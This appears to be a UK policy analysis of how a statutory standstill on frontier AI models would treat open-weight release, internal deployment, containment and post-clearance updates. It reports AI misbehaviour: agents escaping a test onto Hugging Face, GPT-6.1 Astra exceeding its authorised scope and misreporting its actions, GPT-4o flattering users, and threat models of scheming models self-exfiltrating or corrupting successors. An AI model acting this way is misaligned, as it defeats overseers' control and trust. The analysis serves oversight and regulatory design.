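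Evidence of actual harm has grown more slowly than evidence of what the models can do. Burnham told MPs that the National Cyber Security Centre had received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months, but that figure does not separate open models from hosted ones. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes how much risk open models add to that from closed models as still unclear. This evidence is weak support for a permanent ban. A review of a few weeks needs less evidence, because it delays the benefits of a safe model only briefly, while the harm from a dangerous one could last for years.

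### Tiers, and models already cleared for hosted access

*Beyond the Binary* comes from the Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank. Özcan and colleagues want the conditions for publication to become stricter as models become more capable. A developer would publish only when there is credible evidence that it can manage the risks. They suggest that bodies such as AISI develop the risk thresholds and test methods. The evidence could be a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, the same writers suggest that developers might one day give the weights of the most sensitive models only to verified users for approved purposes.

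A standstill could use the lower tiers directly. Weak models would need no review, stronger ones would need a short review, and the strongest would stay on hold until the reviewing body accepted the safety case. The verified-user tier resembles trusted-user access but is less secure, because the developer can't cut anyone off and one careless or dishonest recipient can publish the weights. The statute should treat release to this tier as publication unless the recipients are few and work on machines from which they can't copy the weights.

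The tiers also help when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model that reviewers have cleared only for hosted access. That clearance relied on filters, account checks and the developer's ability to withdraw the model, all of which are lost once the weights are published. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to consider what the model could do after malicious fine-tuning. The review for hosted access may not have tested this.

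OpenAI ran such a test on gpt-oss before publishing it. The company fine-tuned the model for malicious tasks and concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. Özcan and colleagues object that this standard shifts with each release. If each developer may publish a model slightly stronger than the last open one, small steps can add up to a very dangerous model without any reviewer finding a large increase. The comparison is still useful, because blocking a model achieves little when an equally capable one is free to download. Reviewers could use it alongside fixed limits that apply whatever the comparison shows.

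Publishing a frontier model's weights should therefore always need its own clearance, though not always a full review. If the reviewers have already tested identical weights, they can reuse the earlier results on ability and add the fine-tuning tests. Until publication is cleared, the developer could be ordered to keep the weights private while its hosted service continues. Clearance for publication could also cover hosted access, since anyone would then be free to host the model.

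Developers will often change the model between hosting it and publishing weights. In August Meta planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2, after offering Muse Spark 1.1 only as a closed model. Clearance to host version 1.1 would be only a starting point for reviewing 1.2.

### Publishers abroad, mirrors and leaks

A Chinese developer with no office, staff or customers in Britain could post the weights of a frontier model on a foreign site. Parliament could make that an offence, but nobody could realistically enforce it. A territorial test based on the user's location would cover the upload, since people in Britain can download it, but the developer could still ignore a British order. Blocking British downloads would add little, because anybody abroad could pass the file on.

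Some foreign developers announce a publication date in advance. In July, AISI said it would test Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, once the weights were public. Moonshot had already said it would publish them at the end of that month. A test after publication is too late to inform a hold, so the reviewing body could use such a gap to ask for early access. In return, ministers could offer a foreign developer faster approval for its hosted products, though a company that doesn't want business in Britain would have little reason to agree.

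Once a foreign developer has published a model's weights, the UK can give orders only to those who distribute or run the model in Britain. NTIA suggested that the US government could require platforms to keep restricted weights off their sites, and MacCarthy argues that a ban could work through repositories and cloud companies. MacCarthy also quotes the writer Tony Peng's objection that such a ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the file anyway. A ban would make casual misuse harder, but it could also deny a British bank the model that an attacker overseas is using against it. Orders against British hosts should therefore require the reviewing body to find that wider hosting in Britain would add a serious risk, and the body should be able to exempt defenders and researchers.

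The authority can act much more easily against a UK university that mirrors the file (offers its own copy for download). It can order the university to close the public page and stop passing the file on. It should normally let the university keep a private copy for research, because deleting one copy of a file already available worldwide would achieve almost nothing. The mirror shouldn't need a separate review, since it can follow the status of the original. The university should be liable only once it knew or ought to have known that the model was on hold. The order should also cover compressed or lightly altered copies, because otherwise the university could change a few numbers in the file and upload it again without breaching the order.

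The statute shouldn't treat a leak of weights as publication by the developer, because the developer didn't choose to publish them. The developer should have a duty to protect the weights of a held model and to report a leak within hours. The authority could order it to help repositories recognise the file, to warn partners and to preserve records of who had access. Repositories and cloud companies could be ordered to remove copies, and people in Britain could be forbidden to redistribute them. Anyone who stole the weights may already have committed an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990.

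A leak also changes the case for any hold on the hosted version, because attackers may have the model without safeguards while defenders are still waiting for the safer version. But if a leak ended the hold automatically, a developer that wanted to release sooner would have a reason to be careless about security. The reviewing body should instead decide within days of a leak whether to allow early release of the hosted version. The developer should still need clearance to publish the weights officially, because an official copy with instructions would reach many people who would not look for a stolen one.

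## Use inside the developer's own company

A developer can put a frontier model to work without publishing its weights or giving any outsider access. Staff can use it to write the company's software, and agents running on it can plan and carry out experiments for the next model. Rules on launches, previews and publication would not apply to this use. A drafter who wants the standstill to begin before internal use has to make internal deployment a separate restricted act. The definition of internal deployment must exclude training and testing, because a developer barred from both would have nothing to submit for review.

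### Where testing ends and use begins

Most definitions of internal deployment depend on who has access. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025), a report from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, defines it as making a system available for access or use "exclusively for the developing organization". Under this definition, a company has internally deployed a model as soon as its own testers can log in. That is harmless in a general discussion, but a hold that copied the definition would forbid the tests the review depends on.

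A model is in internal deployment when its developer relies on its output or actions for anything except training or evaluating that same model. An engineer who asks the model to fix a bug, grades the answer and discards it is only testing the model. But if the fix goes into the company's software, the model is in internal deployment, even if the engineer also fills in a feedback form. If collecting feedback were enough to make the work a test, a company could call months of real work an evaluation. The "primary purpose" wording in California's SB 53 has this weakness.

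The definition also has to cover unfinished models. Anthropic gave its staff several snapshots of Claude Opus 4.6 during the later stages of training, "with increasingly broad uptake as time went on". A rule that applied only after training ended would have missed this use.

The output test covers agents that run the company's research, although their developer may describe everything they do as research, because they are doing work and only research on the model itself counts as testing. Generating training data is harder to classify. When a model generates examples for its own further training, that is part of training it. Generating examples for its successor, or grading the successor's answers, counts as internal deployment because the company is relying on the model to build something else. This will happen often, since Anthropic already uses existing Claude models to help develop later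 ones.

Contractors make it harder to define who is inside the company. *Internal deployment in the AI Act* (Pistillo, 2026), a legal commentary, collects definitions that differ on this point. Meta's safety framework counts a model as internal only if nobody but Meta personnel can use it, while another definition also allows a few outside experts given access by the company. A contract programmer who works on the developer's machines and gives the developer everything the model produces counts as an employee for this purpose. A consultancy that also uses the model for its own clients is a trusted user, and the rules for previews should apply to it.

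Sister companies are legally separate but have the same owner. Alphabet, for example, owns both Google DeepMind, which develops frontier models, and Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs. The two have shared AlphaFold, a specialised model that predicts protein structures. If they shared a frontier model in the same way, a group-wide definition of "internal" would treat the model as if it had never left the developer. That definition would also let well over 100,000 Alphabet employees use a model that was meant to be on hold. It seems safer to count as internal only the company that builds the model and any sister company whose staff help build it, and to treat the rest of the group as outside users.

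Finally, a model can affect the public even if no one outside the company has access to it. A developer might use a held model to decide which customers' accounts to close, or to filter what customers see. A ban on using the model to answer UK users would not cover these uses, because the customers never receive an answer from the model. The drafter can treat them as a kind of release by extending the ban to decisions about UK users.

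### What can happen before a launch

Developers often use models internally for weeks or months before release. Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, in *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, found that Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the public heard of it. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it in 2023. The evaluator METR estimated that in February and March 2026 the best internal models were about two months ahead of the best public ones on average.

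A lead of two months matters because staff may use the model with fewer safeguards than customers would get, and may give it access to the company's code, computers and unreleased research. *Managing Risks from Internal AI Systems*, from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes internal models as a prime target for theft and sabotage, including by foreign states, and says developers' security is probably inadequate. It also warns that a future model might itself cause harm inside the company by running unauthorised copies of itself on company servers, leaking its own source code, or corrupting the development of later models.

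Stix and colleagues concentrate on the last kind of danger. They fear that a developer might hand its research to a "scheming" system, one that covertly pursues goals its developer did not intend. Such a system could gain computing power and permissions as the company relied on it more, and could pass its aims on to later models. A launch review might come too late, because the reviewers would be examining a model that the scheming system had helped build. In the second scenario in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, a company whose models speed up its own research could pull so far ahead of its competitors and of governments that nobody could effectively oversee it.

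Both scenarios were largely speculative when Apollo published them in April 2025, but their premise that companies would use their models to build better models no longer is. On 29 November 2026 AISI's directors wrote to the prime minister that developers were doing this, with evidence that it was speeding up development (de Zoete and Burnikell, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, 2026). They said it was highly uncertain how far this would go and whether AI could eventually build more capable AI without any human involvement. Burnham read parts of the letter to MPs the next day, in an exchange that Byrne published.

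A definition limited to release also misses models that developers may never release. AI researchers are among a developer's scarcest and most expensive staff, so a company may earn more by keeping a model that can do part of their work than by selling competitors access to it. Stix and colleagues expect developers to cut back outside access for this reason. The restricted models of 2026 show that a company can hold back its strongest model and still have a business, but they don't confirm the prediction, because developers mostly gave security as their reason for the restrictions.

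### The escape in July and rules on containment

Campaigners for earlier controls often cite the July incident in which OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into Hugging Face. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, raised it with Narayan on 4 September in *AI safety and ARIA governance* (House of Commons, 2026). She asked what reporting rules applied to such incidents, whether developers' safety evaluations before deployment were robust enough, and whether voluntary commitments still sufficed. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee treats the problem as wider than one company, referring to AI agents that have broken out of test environments, accessed government systems and bypassed safeguards.

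A hold on internal deployment, like a hold on release, would probably not have applied in July, because the agents were under evaluation and any workable hold has to permit evaluation. If OpenAI had instead used the same agents for its research and they had broken out during that work, an internal hold would have prevented the incident, but only until reviewers cleared the model.

The incident is therefore better evidence for containment rules, which govern how a company runs a powerful model rather than whether it may. Such rules could require a developer to:

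- separate test systems from the internet and from its own live systems
- check that separation before each test
- record what the agents do
- keep a means of stopping them that the agents can't reach
- report an escape within hours

These duties would apply to both testing and real work, and would continue after clearance. They would also cover ordinary mistakes. For example, if someone leaves a supposedly sealed test network connected to the internet, a model told to attack a practice target may attack a real one, even though no one has released or deployed anything.

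A developer whose test goes wrong probably commits no offence under existing criminal law, because an offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised. If a standstill leads developers to run more tests for dangerous capabilities, models will have more chances to escape, which is a good reason to pass containment rules alongside the standstill.

Britain already regulates laboratory work with genetically modified organisms in this way. The Genetically Modified Organisms (Contained Use) Regulations 2014 set containment measures according to risk. A laboratory must notify the Health and Safety Executive of less dangerous work, but needs its consent before starting work in the most dangerous classes. Stix and colleagues draw a similar lesson from other industries, including those that handle toxins, new chemicals and pesticides, where regulators limit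 access inside an organisation before it sells anything. The comparison is imperfect because a biologist can usually tell from the organism which class applies, while an AI developer may have to use a model to learn what it can do.

### What a bar on internal use would cost

Much of what developers know about a model comes from working with it. Engineers who use it all day notice problems that a short set of prepared questions may not reveal, such as invented test results or ignored instructions. Safety teams also use the newest model to look for flaws in itself and other models. A ban on internal use would stop some of this work, or push it into whatever the statute defined as testing. It would come close to a ban on research, even if the statute expressly allowed research.

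Internal use would also be hard to observe. Anyone can see a public launch, and partners in a preview may talk about it. Internal use leaves no trace outside the company, so the authority would have to rely on the developer's records, whistleblowers or on-site inspectors. Stix and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders know little about how companies use their own models, and more recent disclosure has been patchy. Byrne told Burnham on 30 November that Anthropic had recently redacted much of the evidence an evaluator published about how the company uses AI to keep AI safe. Burnham's principles include independent experts, "potentially embedded within the AI labs". They would help a good deal, but companies have no duty to admit them.

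Most frontier developers are outside the UK, along with most of their staff and computers. The main exception is Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. A direct ban would therefore fall hardest on the developer with the most British researchers. An American company could comply by cutting off its London office while its staff in San Francisco carried on. The model would still be doing the same work with the same risks, and Britain would have fewer people who understood it.

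Parliament can't easily forbid a company in California to use its own model. A more practical option is to require the company to explain that use before it sells the model to British customers. This requirement wouldn't affect a company that doesn't want British customers, or a model that is never sold.

### Whether the EU AI Act already covers internal use

The AI Act does not state whether it applies to internal deployment. Pistillo works through several phrases in the Act that might cover it, one at a time. Pistillo, who co-wrote *AI Behind Closed Doors*, favours more oversight but gives the counterarguments a fair amount of space.

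For AI systems, the best argument comes from the definition of "putting into service", which includes supplying a system "for own use in the Union". A company that gives an internal coding agent to staff in its Dublin office seems to do that. The words "own use" would have no purpose if a company couldn't "supply" itself. The doubtful part is "in the Union", since no court has decided whether access by a few European employees is enough.

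The Act also applies to "deployers" in the EU, defined as anyone who uses an AI system under their own authority. On its plain wording, this definition covers internal use, wherever the developer built the system. But it has little practical effect, because most of the duties on deployers concern high-risk uses such as recruitment, and software engineering is not normally a high-risk use.

A third phrase extends the Act to developers abroad when people in the EU use "the output produced by the AI system". On Pistillo's reading, this could apply to an American company that runs a research agent in the United States and sends the results to colleagues in Europe. The wording permits this reading, but it would also bring in a great deal of ordinary office work, so a court might well look for a narrower meaning.

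The least convincing route relies on "placing on the market", which Pistillo interprets using other EU texts. The Commission's guide to product law treats supply in a "business related context" as commercial, and a deforestation regulation includes use in the trader's own business. Together, these could mean that a company places a system on the market by using it at work. Pistillo doubts that this fits the words' natural meaning, and this reading would leave very little difference between placing a system on the market and putting it into service.

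All this concerns systems, but the Act's main duties on frontier developers, such as assessing systemic risks, apply to models. Models have no equivalent of "putting into service", so Pistillo needs another step. Under Recital 97, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, a model counts as placed on the market once its provider builds it into its own system and puts that system into service. A frontier model can do little useful work inside a company until somebody connects it to tools, files and computing power, which makes it part of a system. For example, Google used AlphaEvolve, a coding agent built on Gemini models, to make its data centres more efficient and to speed up the training of the models it runs on. If using AlphaEvolve internally puts it into service, Google has placed the Gemini models inside it on the market, even if no customer has used those versions.

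Pistillo finds this the more persuasive argument for models, and its steps follow from one another. However, it rests on a recital, which can help a court interpret an EU law but can't create a duty that the articles don't contain. The same recital also greatly narrows the argument's scope by exempting a provider's own model when it is used for purely internal processes that are not essential to supplying a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights.

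The Commission's guidelines for providers use much the same test, which is why their list of ways to place a model on the market includes some internal processes. Pistillo cites this item in support of a broad reading, but the qualification about essential processes weakens that support. A model that detects fraud on the developer's paid service probably passes the test, and one that drafts the staff newsletter does not. The test is least clear for AI research, the use that most worries Stix and colleagues. A developer could argue that its current products would work without the research agents. A regulator could reply that a company whose business is selling new models can't stay in that business without research.

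Article 2(8) of the EU AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a company places a model or system on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo concludes that this exclusion covers work before internal deployment but not internal deployment itself, so European lawyers must distinguish testing from use, much as a British drafter must. Article 2(6) excludes models and systems that a company develops and puts into service for the "sole purpose" of scientific research and development. A model that the company also means to sell would seem to fail that condition. A model built only to automate AI research might meet it, if a court accepted a company's commercial research as scientific. The Act could then cover a coding assistant intended for sale but exempt a more powerful research system used only inside the company.

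Stix and colleagues reviewed more than 20 passed and proposed texts from the United States and the EU, and concluded that in most of them "deploy" could mean more than public or commercial release. This shows only that the broader reading is possible. Since then, California has defined "deploy" to exclude the developer's own use, while the version of New York's RAISE Act that legislators first passed, in June 2025, included it. The drafter of a British statute should settle the question in the definition, because otherwise the courts would have to decide it with penalties at stake.

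### Reporting duties and developers' own promises

Under SB 53, a large developer's published safety framework must explain how the company assesses and manages catastrophic risk from "the internal use of its frontier models", including the risk that a model gets round oversight. The developer must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. The state can keep these summaries out of public records, so a company can be franker in them than in a published document.

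This duty is light and would not give a British reviewing body enough warning. If internal models are about two months ahead of public ones, a developer reporting every three months could start using a model internally and release it weeks later, all between two summaries. The summary also covers risks the company has already assessed, so it does not give notice that the company is about to start using a particular model.

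Companies that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models agree to describe in more detail how they have used a model, including to develop, oversee or evaluate other models. They also agree to go ahead with a model's development, release or use only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. But the description is part of a report they prepare for the model's release, by which time much of the internal use has already taken place.

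METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds that developers' own safety policies set conditions for halting development as well as deployment if a dangerous ability appears before adequate safeguards are ready. Several contain thresholds for automated AI research, an ability that matters mainly inside the company. In the 2025 versions that Pistillo quotes, Anthropic's threshold was the ability to "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher", and Google's was the ability to accelerate AI progress substantially compared with historical rates. OpenAI's 2025 framework required safeguards during development, not just before deployment, once a model reached the framework's highest capability level.

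A drafter could start from these thresholds, but some are easier for an outsider to check than others. Reviewers can give a model the tasks of a junior researcher and see how many it completes. Faster progress is harder to check, because nobody can be sure of it until some time afterwards, and then people will disagree about the cause. The company also does the testing, interprets the result and can rewrite the framework.

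The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee discusses internal deployment together with training and "enforceable containment", separately from safety evidence before release and the power to stop a model. This separation is sensible because rules on a company's internal work can apply all the time, while a standstill is temporary. A statute could also fill the committee's gap on internal controls this way, without extending the standstill to internal use.

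### Three designs for the statute

A full hold on internal use would bar the developer from relying on a new model until the reviewing body cleared it, with exemptions for training and testing. Of the three designs, only this one would stop the developer from putting a dangerous model to use. It would also require clearance for a model that may change every week. If Anthropic had needed permission for each snapshot of Opus 4.6, AISI's hundred or so technical specialists could have spent the winter reviewing one company's models. And because the developer would be penalised for use but not for testing, it would have a strong incentive to call its use testing. A narrower version could hold only the riskiest uses, such as letting agents change a successor's training or the company's security systems without human approval. Staff could then use the model for ordinary programming, but the authority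 would still need someone inside the company to check compliance.

Notice is a much lighter duty. The developer would tell the reviewing body when a model crossed a capability threshold, or shortly before it began using such a model internally, and could then carry on. Stix and colleagues similarly propose that companies write a system card (an account of a model's abilities, test results and safety measures) before internal deployment and share it with selected government agencies. The statute would also have to require tests at fixed points, because a company that doesn't test for an ability won't find out that its model has crossed the threshold. With an earlier trigger based on training compute, like the EU's, the authority could learn which models to expect.

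American developers may hesitate to send such notices abroad. In June the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's strongest models, and it might also object to developers sending the UK a detailed account of an unreleased model's hacking capabilities. A notice would still be useful without those details, because the reviewing body mainly needs to know that the model exists, roughly what it can do, what the company uses it for and when the company hopes to release it.

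In the third design, internal deployment starts the review period, but the hold bars only outside release. The developer tells the reviewing body on the first day of real internal use and gives it access for testing. Staff keep working with the model while the reviewers examine it. If a review takes eight weeks, a model with a two-month internal lead would finish review about when its developer wanted to launch it. Mythos Preview, with six weeks of internal use, would have had two weeks of review left on its announcement date. GPT-4 would have finished review about four months before launch. If the review period started only when the developer asked to launch, all three models would wait the full eight weeks. Reviewers would also have more time. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra over four days in the week before its launch, which left very little time to act on the results.

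This design also reverses the incentive to hide internal use, because a developer that reports late starts its own clock late. But it creates an incentive to report too early. A company could give a half-trained snapshot to three engineers, declare it deployed and present a much stronger model eight weeks later. The clock should therefore run only while reviewers have access to a version close to the one the company plans to release, and they should recheck the final version before the hold ends.

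The table applies the three designs to some real and invented cases. It assumes that testing is exempt and that the UK can enforce its rules only against companies that have British staff or want British customers.

| Case | Hold on internal use | Notice at a threshold | Clock starts at internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents escape during an internal test, as in July 2026 | No effect | Early warning at most | No effect |
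| Staff use Mythos Preview for six weeks before its announcement | Barred until cleared | Allowed, and the authority knows | Allowed, and six weeks of the review are over |
| London developer uses a research model that it never plans to release | Barred until cleared | Allowed, and the authority knows | Review takes place, but there is no release to hold |
| American developer has no British staff or customers | Unenforceable | Unenforceable | No effect |
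| Developer changes the model every week during internal use | May need repeated clearance | One notice with updates | Reviewers recheck the final version |

For most frontier models, starting the clock at internal use seems the best of the three options, because it gives reviewers more time without stopping anybody's work. It does nothing about models that stay inside the company. For those, a statute would need the notice duty, containment rules, and a power to order a developer to stop a particular internal use if a notice or an incident revealed a serious danger. In practice, that order would be enforceable mainly against developers with staff or computers in Britain.

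The start date will matter to the developer, so the statute should say how to prove it. A developer could keep a log of who first used each version of a model for real work, on which systems and with what permissions. Companies that take security seriously should already have most of this information. If the log is missing or unreliable, the start date could be the day the reviewing body gets access to the model.

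## When the developer's own update needs a fresh review

Developers will probably change a model within weeks of its clearance, so the review trigger must separate the updates that need a fresh review from the many that don't. Without any further review, a developer could get clearance for a modest model and then turn it into a much stronger one, but if every change started a new hold, developers would put off repairs to avoid the queue.

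### What can change after clearance

A developer can alter a cleared model in at least six ways, and only the first always changes its weights:

- train it further, to add skills, correct its behaviour or change its tone
- rewrite the system prompt, which can affect every answer from that minute on
- strengthen, weaken or remove safeguards
- add tools or a better scaffold
- allow more computation per answer, which generally helps models that reason step by step with hard problems
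- widen the context, the amount of text the model can take into account at once, so that it can search a whole program for flaws instead of a few files

Each kind of change undermines a different part of the review. For example, AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra with its cyber safeguards off, so the results would still be a fair guide to what the model can do if OpenAI later weakened those safeguards. They would be much less reliable if OpenAI gave the model a better scaffold or ten times as long to work on each task.

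The statute can exclude outright any update that does none of these things, such as a price cut or a new button in the app.

### Updates that went wrong

On 25 April 2025, nearly a year after launching GPT-4o, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to the model in ChatGPT without changing its name. Within days, users were posting conversations in which the model flattered them absurdly and praised reckless plans. OpenAI later explained that it had, among other changes, added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. This had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

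The update had passed OpenAI's own checks. Its test scores looked good, and a trial with a small share of users suggested people liked it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks included no test for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), and the company released the update. On the night of 27 April it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

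In July 2025 xAI changed the instructions for Grok, its chatbot, which replies publicly to posts on the social network X. Among other things, xAI told Grok not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct, and to reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok then praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks. xAI said that the new instructions were active for 16 hours and that they, not the underlying language model, were the cause. Comparing the model's weights before and after the change would have shown no difference.

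Two months earlier, someone had bypassed xAI's review of prompt changes, and Grok had started bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. A duty to seek clearance before changing a prompt does not stop someone who ignores it, so the developer also needs to control who can change prompts and log every change.

Parliament would presumably want a standstill to address graver dangers than flattery or offensive posts. But a little more training or a few new sentences in a prompt could just as quickly make a model more willing to help with an attack.

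GPT-6.1 Astra is a closer match for the dangers a standstill is meant to address. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people expected a major improvement despite the small change in version number, especially in handling tasks without human help. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

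The new version did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) describes these as tests of whether the model stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported its own actions. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) adds that the model was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back. An Associated Press story in Japan Today, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*, calls OpenAI's decision to hold the model back a delay, while others call it a cancellation. OpenAI's next Astra release was GPT-6.2, in November.

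The same story reports that GPT-6.1 Astra had become more persistent in completing tasks, and that OpenAI had to weigh this against unauthorised behaviour. Persistence makes an agent more useful but can also lead it to exceed limits set by its user. A review trigger that measured only ability would have recorded this as an improvement. If the law had let point releases rely on the previous model's clearance, only OpenAI's own caution would have kept GPT-6.1 Astra from the public.

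### Version names and fixed dates

The simplest trigger for a fresh review is a new model name or version number. It needs no testing, and anyone can see when it applies. It would have covered GPT-6.1 Astra. But developers choose the names, and they would quickly learn to avoid a review by keeping the old one. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o had no new name, so this trigger would have missed it.

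The European Commission's guidelines for providers treat everything a developer does to a model after its large initial training run as part of the same model's lifecycle, regardless of what the developer calls the result. The transparency chapter of the EU's voluntary code, reproduced in an unofficial online edition (Zacherl, 2025, *Code of Practice*), requires companies to revise their documentation for "updated versions of the same model" and to keep the older documentation for ten years. This approach suits the EU, where a provider's duties continue after launch, but a standstill that used the same definition would let a developer improve one base model for years after a single clearance.

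Names are still useful as records. The statute could require an identifier that changes whenever the weights, system prompt, safeguards or tools change. Reviewers could then tell which version they had tested and, after an incident, which version was running.

A time trigger sends the model back to the reviewers at fixed intervals, regardless of what its developer has done. The safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues, 2025) requires a company to give the EU's AI Office an updated report on its most capable models at least every six months. The company can skip the update if the model's abilities, behaviour and tools haven't changed, if it will launch a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as similarly safe or safer than a suitable comparison model.

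Reviews on fixed dates are a poor way to catch a bad update. If reviewers had examined GPT-4o at its launch in May 2024 and every six months after that, the April 2025 update would have arrived about three weeks before the next review. GPT-6.1 Astra was due only about a month after its predecessor.

A review on a fixed date catches changes outside the model. Attackers find new ways round safeguards, other companies build better scaffolds, and researchers devise tests that reveal abilities the first reviewers missed. None of these involves an update by the developer, so no other trigger would catch them. But by then people are already using the model, and withdrawing it would be a recall, so the model should stay in service during a scheduled review.

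### Why training compute dates quickly

A compute trigger applies when the developer has used more than a set number of arithmetic operations on further training since clearance. The developer can work out the figure before training starts, and an auditor can check it against computing records.

Developers used such triggers in their first safety policies. In September 2023 Anthropic committed to testing for dangerous abilities at every fourfold increase in "effective compute", and in December 2023 OpenAI chose every twofold increase. Effective compute is the number of operations adjusted for better methods, so if a new technique makes training twice as efficient, the same number of operations counts double. The adjustment is sensible but difficult, because a developer has to measure a model's performance to know how efficient its training was. Once it has measured performance, it might as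 well use that as the trigger.

Both companies later moved away from a simple multiple. Anthropic's 2024 policy kept the fourfold figure as one of two signs that a model was notably more capable, the other being six months' worth of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. OpenAI's 2025 framework applies to new or updated deployments that might plausibly reach a capability threshold that existing safeguards don't address. By December 2025, METR had compared twelve company policies and found that nine included capability thresholds. It also counted nine with rules on when or how often to test.

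A fixed compute figure becomes more lenient as methods improve. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that training becomes about six times as efficient each year. Suppose that a particular improvement to a cleared model takes a third of the computation that went into the original training. A third is also the share that the European Commission uses for models altered by other companies. If efficiency rises sixfold a year, the share needed for the same improvement after *t* years is

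⅓ × 6^(−t)

The developer needs about 14% of the original computation for the same update after six months, about 5.6% after one year, and less than 1% after two years. An update that would have triggered a review at first can therefore be well below the threshold a year later. To keep covering it, the threshold would have to fall by about 14% every month.

The estimate is for AI training in general, and some kinds of update will improve faster than others. The calculation also assumes that the developer keeps updating the same base model. If it trains a new base each year with the better methods, the base also takes less compute to train, and the share may hold steady.

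Absolute compute figures have the same problem. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published on 4 December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities, and that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. California's SB 53 covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting the developer's later fine-tuning. If Kaplan counts training in the same way, most of that year's Claude models fall outside a law written for frontier models. Kaplan also found that public estimates of Claude's training compute were typically too high, so a reviewing body would need the developer's own records.

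Training compute has a more basic weakness as a trigger for reviewing updates, because many updates use none. For example, the July 2025 change to Grok's instructions involved no training.

A trigger can also apply to any new training, regardless of the amount. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day the company confirmed it was shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, proposes requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and a program rewards it for success. The rule would avoid arguments about thresholds and give reviewers early warning. But it would be too broad as a condition of release, because it would treat a short run that corrects a fault the same as one that teaches the model to work alone for days.

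Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Compute is a reasonable basis for requiring developers to notify the reviewing body before a large update, provided that something else determines whether the update needs a review.

### Measuring what the new version can do

A capability trigger is based on a new version's test results, regardless of how the developer improved the model. The developer runs an agreed set of tests on each new version, which goes to the reviewers if its score rises by more than a set margin or crosses a fixed threshold. The same trigger covers improvements from new training, a better scaffold or more computation per answer.

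Developers can often get this information before launch. In August 2026, OpenAI had preliminary evidence that Astra, then unreleased, might reach the "Critical" cybersecurity level in OpenAI's safety framework, as the company disclosed in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*.

But a test stops being useful when models pass it every time. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra both broke into AISI's Zero Energy network in every completed attempt, so the success rate can't show whether the newer model is better, though its speed or cost might. The reviewing body would have to keep building harder tests, which can take months.

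When a model is tested only a few times, a higher success rate can be due to chance. In AISI's tests, the newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts and the older one in 3 of 10. If the two were equally good and the nine successes fell at random across the 20 attempts, the newer one would still get six or more about 18% of the time. A rule that required a review whenever the success rate doubled would have applied here on weak evidence. It could also miss a real gain if the newer version had an unlucky run. The statute should leave the size of the increase that triggers a review, and the number of attempts, to technical rules that the reviewing body can revise.

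Scores also depend on how hard the tester tries. A developer that wants a low score can use a basic scaffold or stop testing early. In METR's comparison, seven of the twelve company policies included a commitment to draw out a model's full abilities during testing. A standstill would need the same commitment from everyone it covers, and the reviewing body should repeat some of the tests itself.

GPT-4o and GPT-6.1 Astra both show why the tests must cover behaviour as well as ability. Useful measures would include how often an agent exceeds its instructions, whether it reports its actions truthfully and whether it refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI found the faults in GPT-6.1 Astra through testing, but it had no score for the fault that mattered in GPT-4o. Any fixed list of measures will have similar gaps, so reports from expert testers should be able to trigger a closer look even when every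 score is good.

OpenAI has since proposed capability thresholds for the whole industry. *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026) argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. An AI-assisted summary on ai-today.org, *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), reports that developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each threshold. OpenAI would judge when a model reaches a threshold partly by its perplexity, a measure of how well it predicts text. The exact threshold has not been decided.

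Perplexity is easy to measure, and because it changes smoothly, it avoids the problem of tests that every model passes. It suits decisions about training a new base model but would work badly as a trigger for reviewing updates. A new tool or a weaker filter can make a model much more dangerous without making it any better at predicting text.

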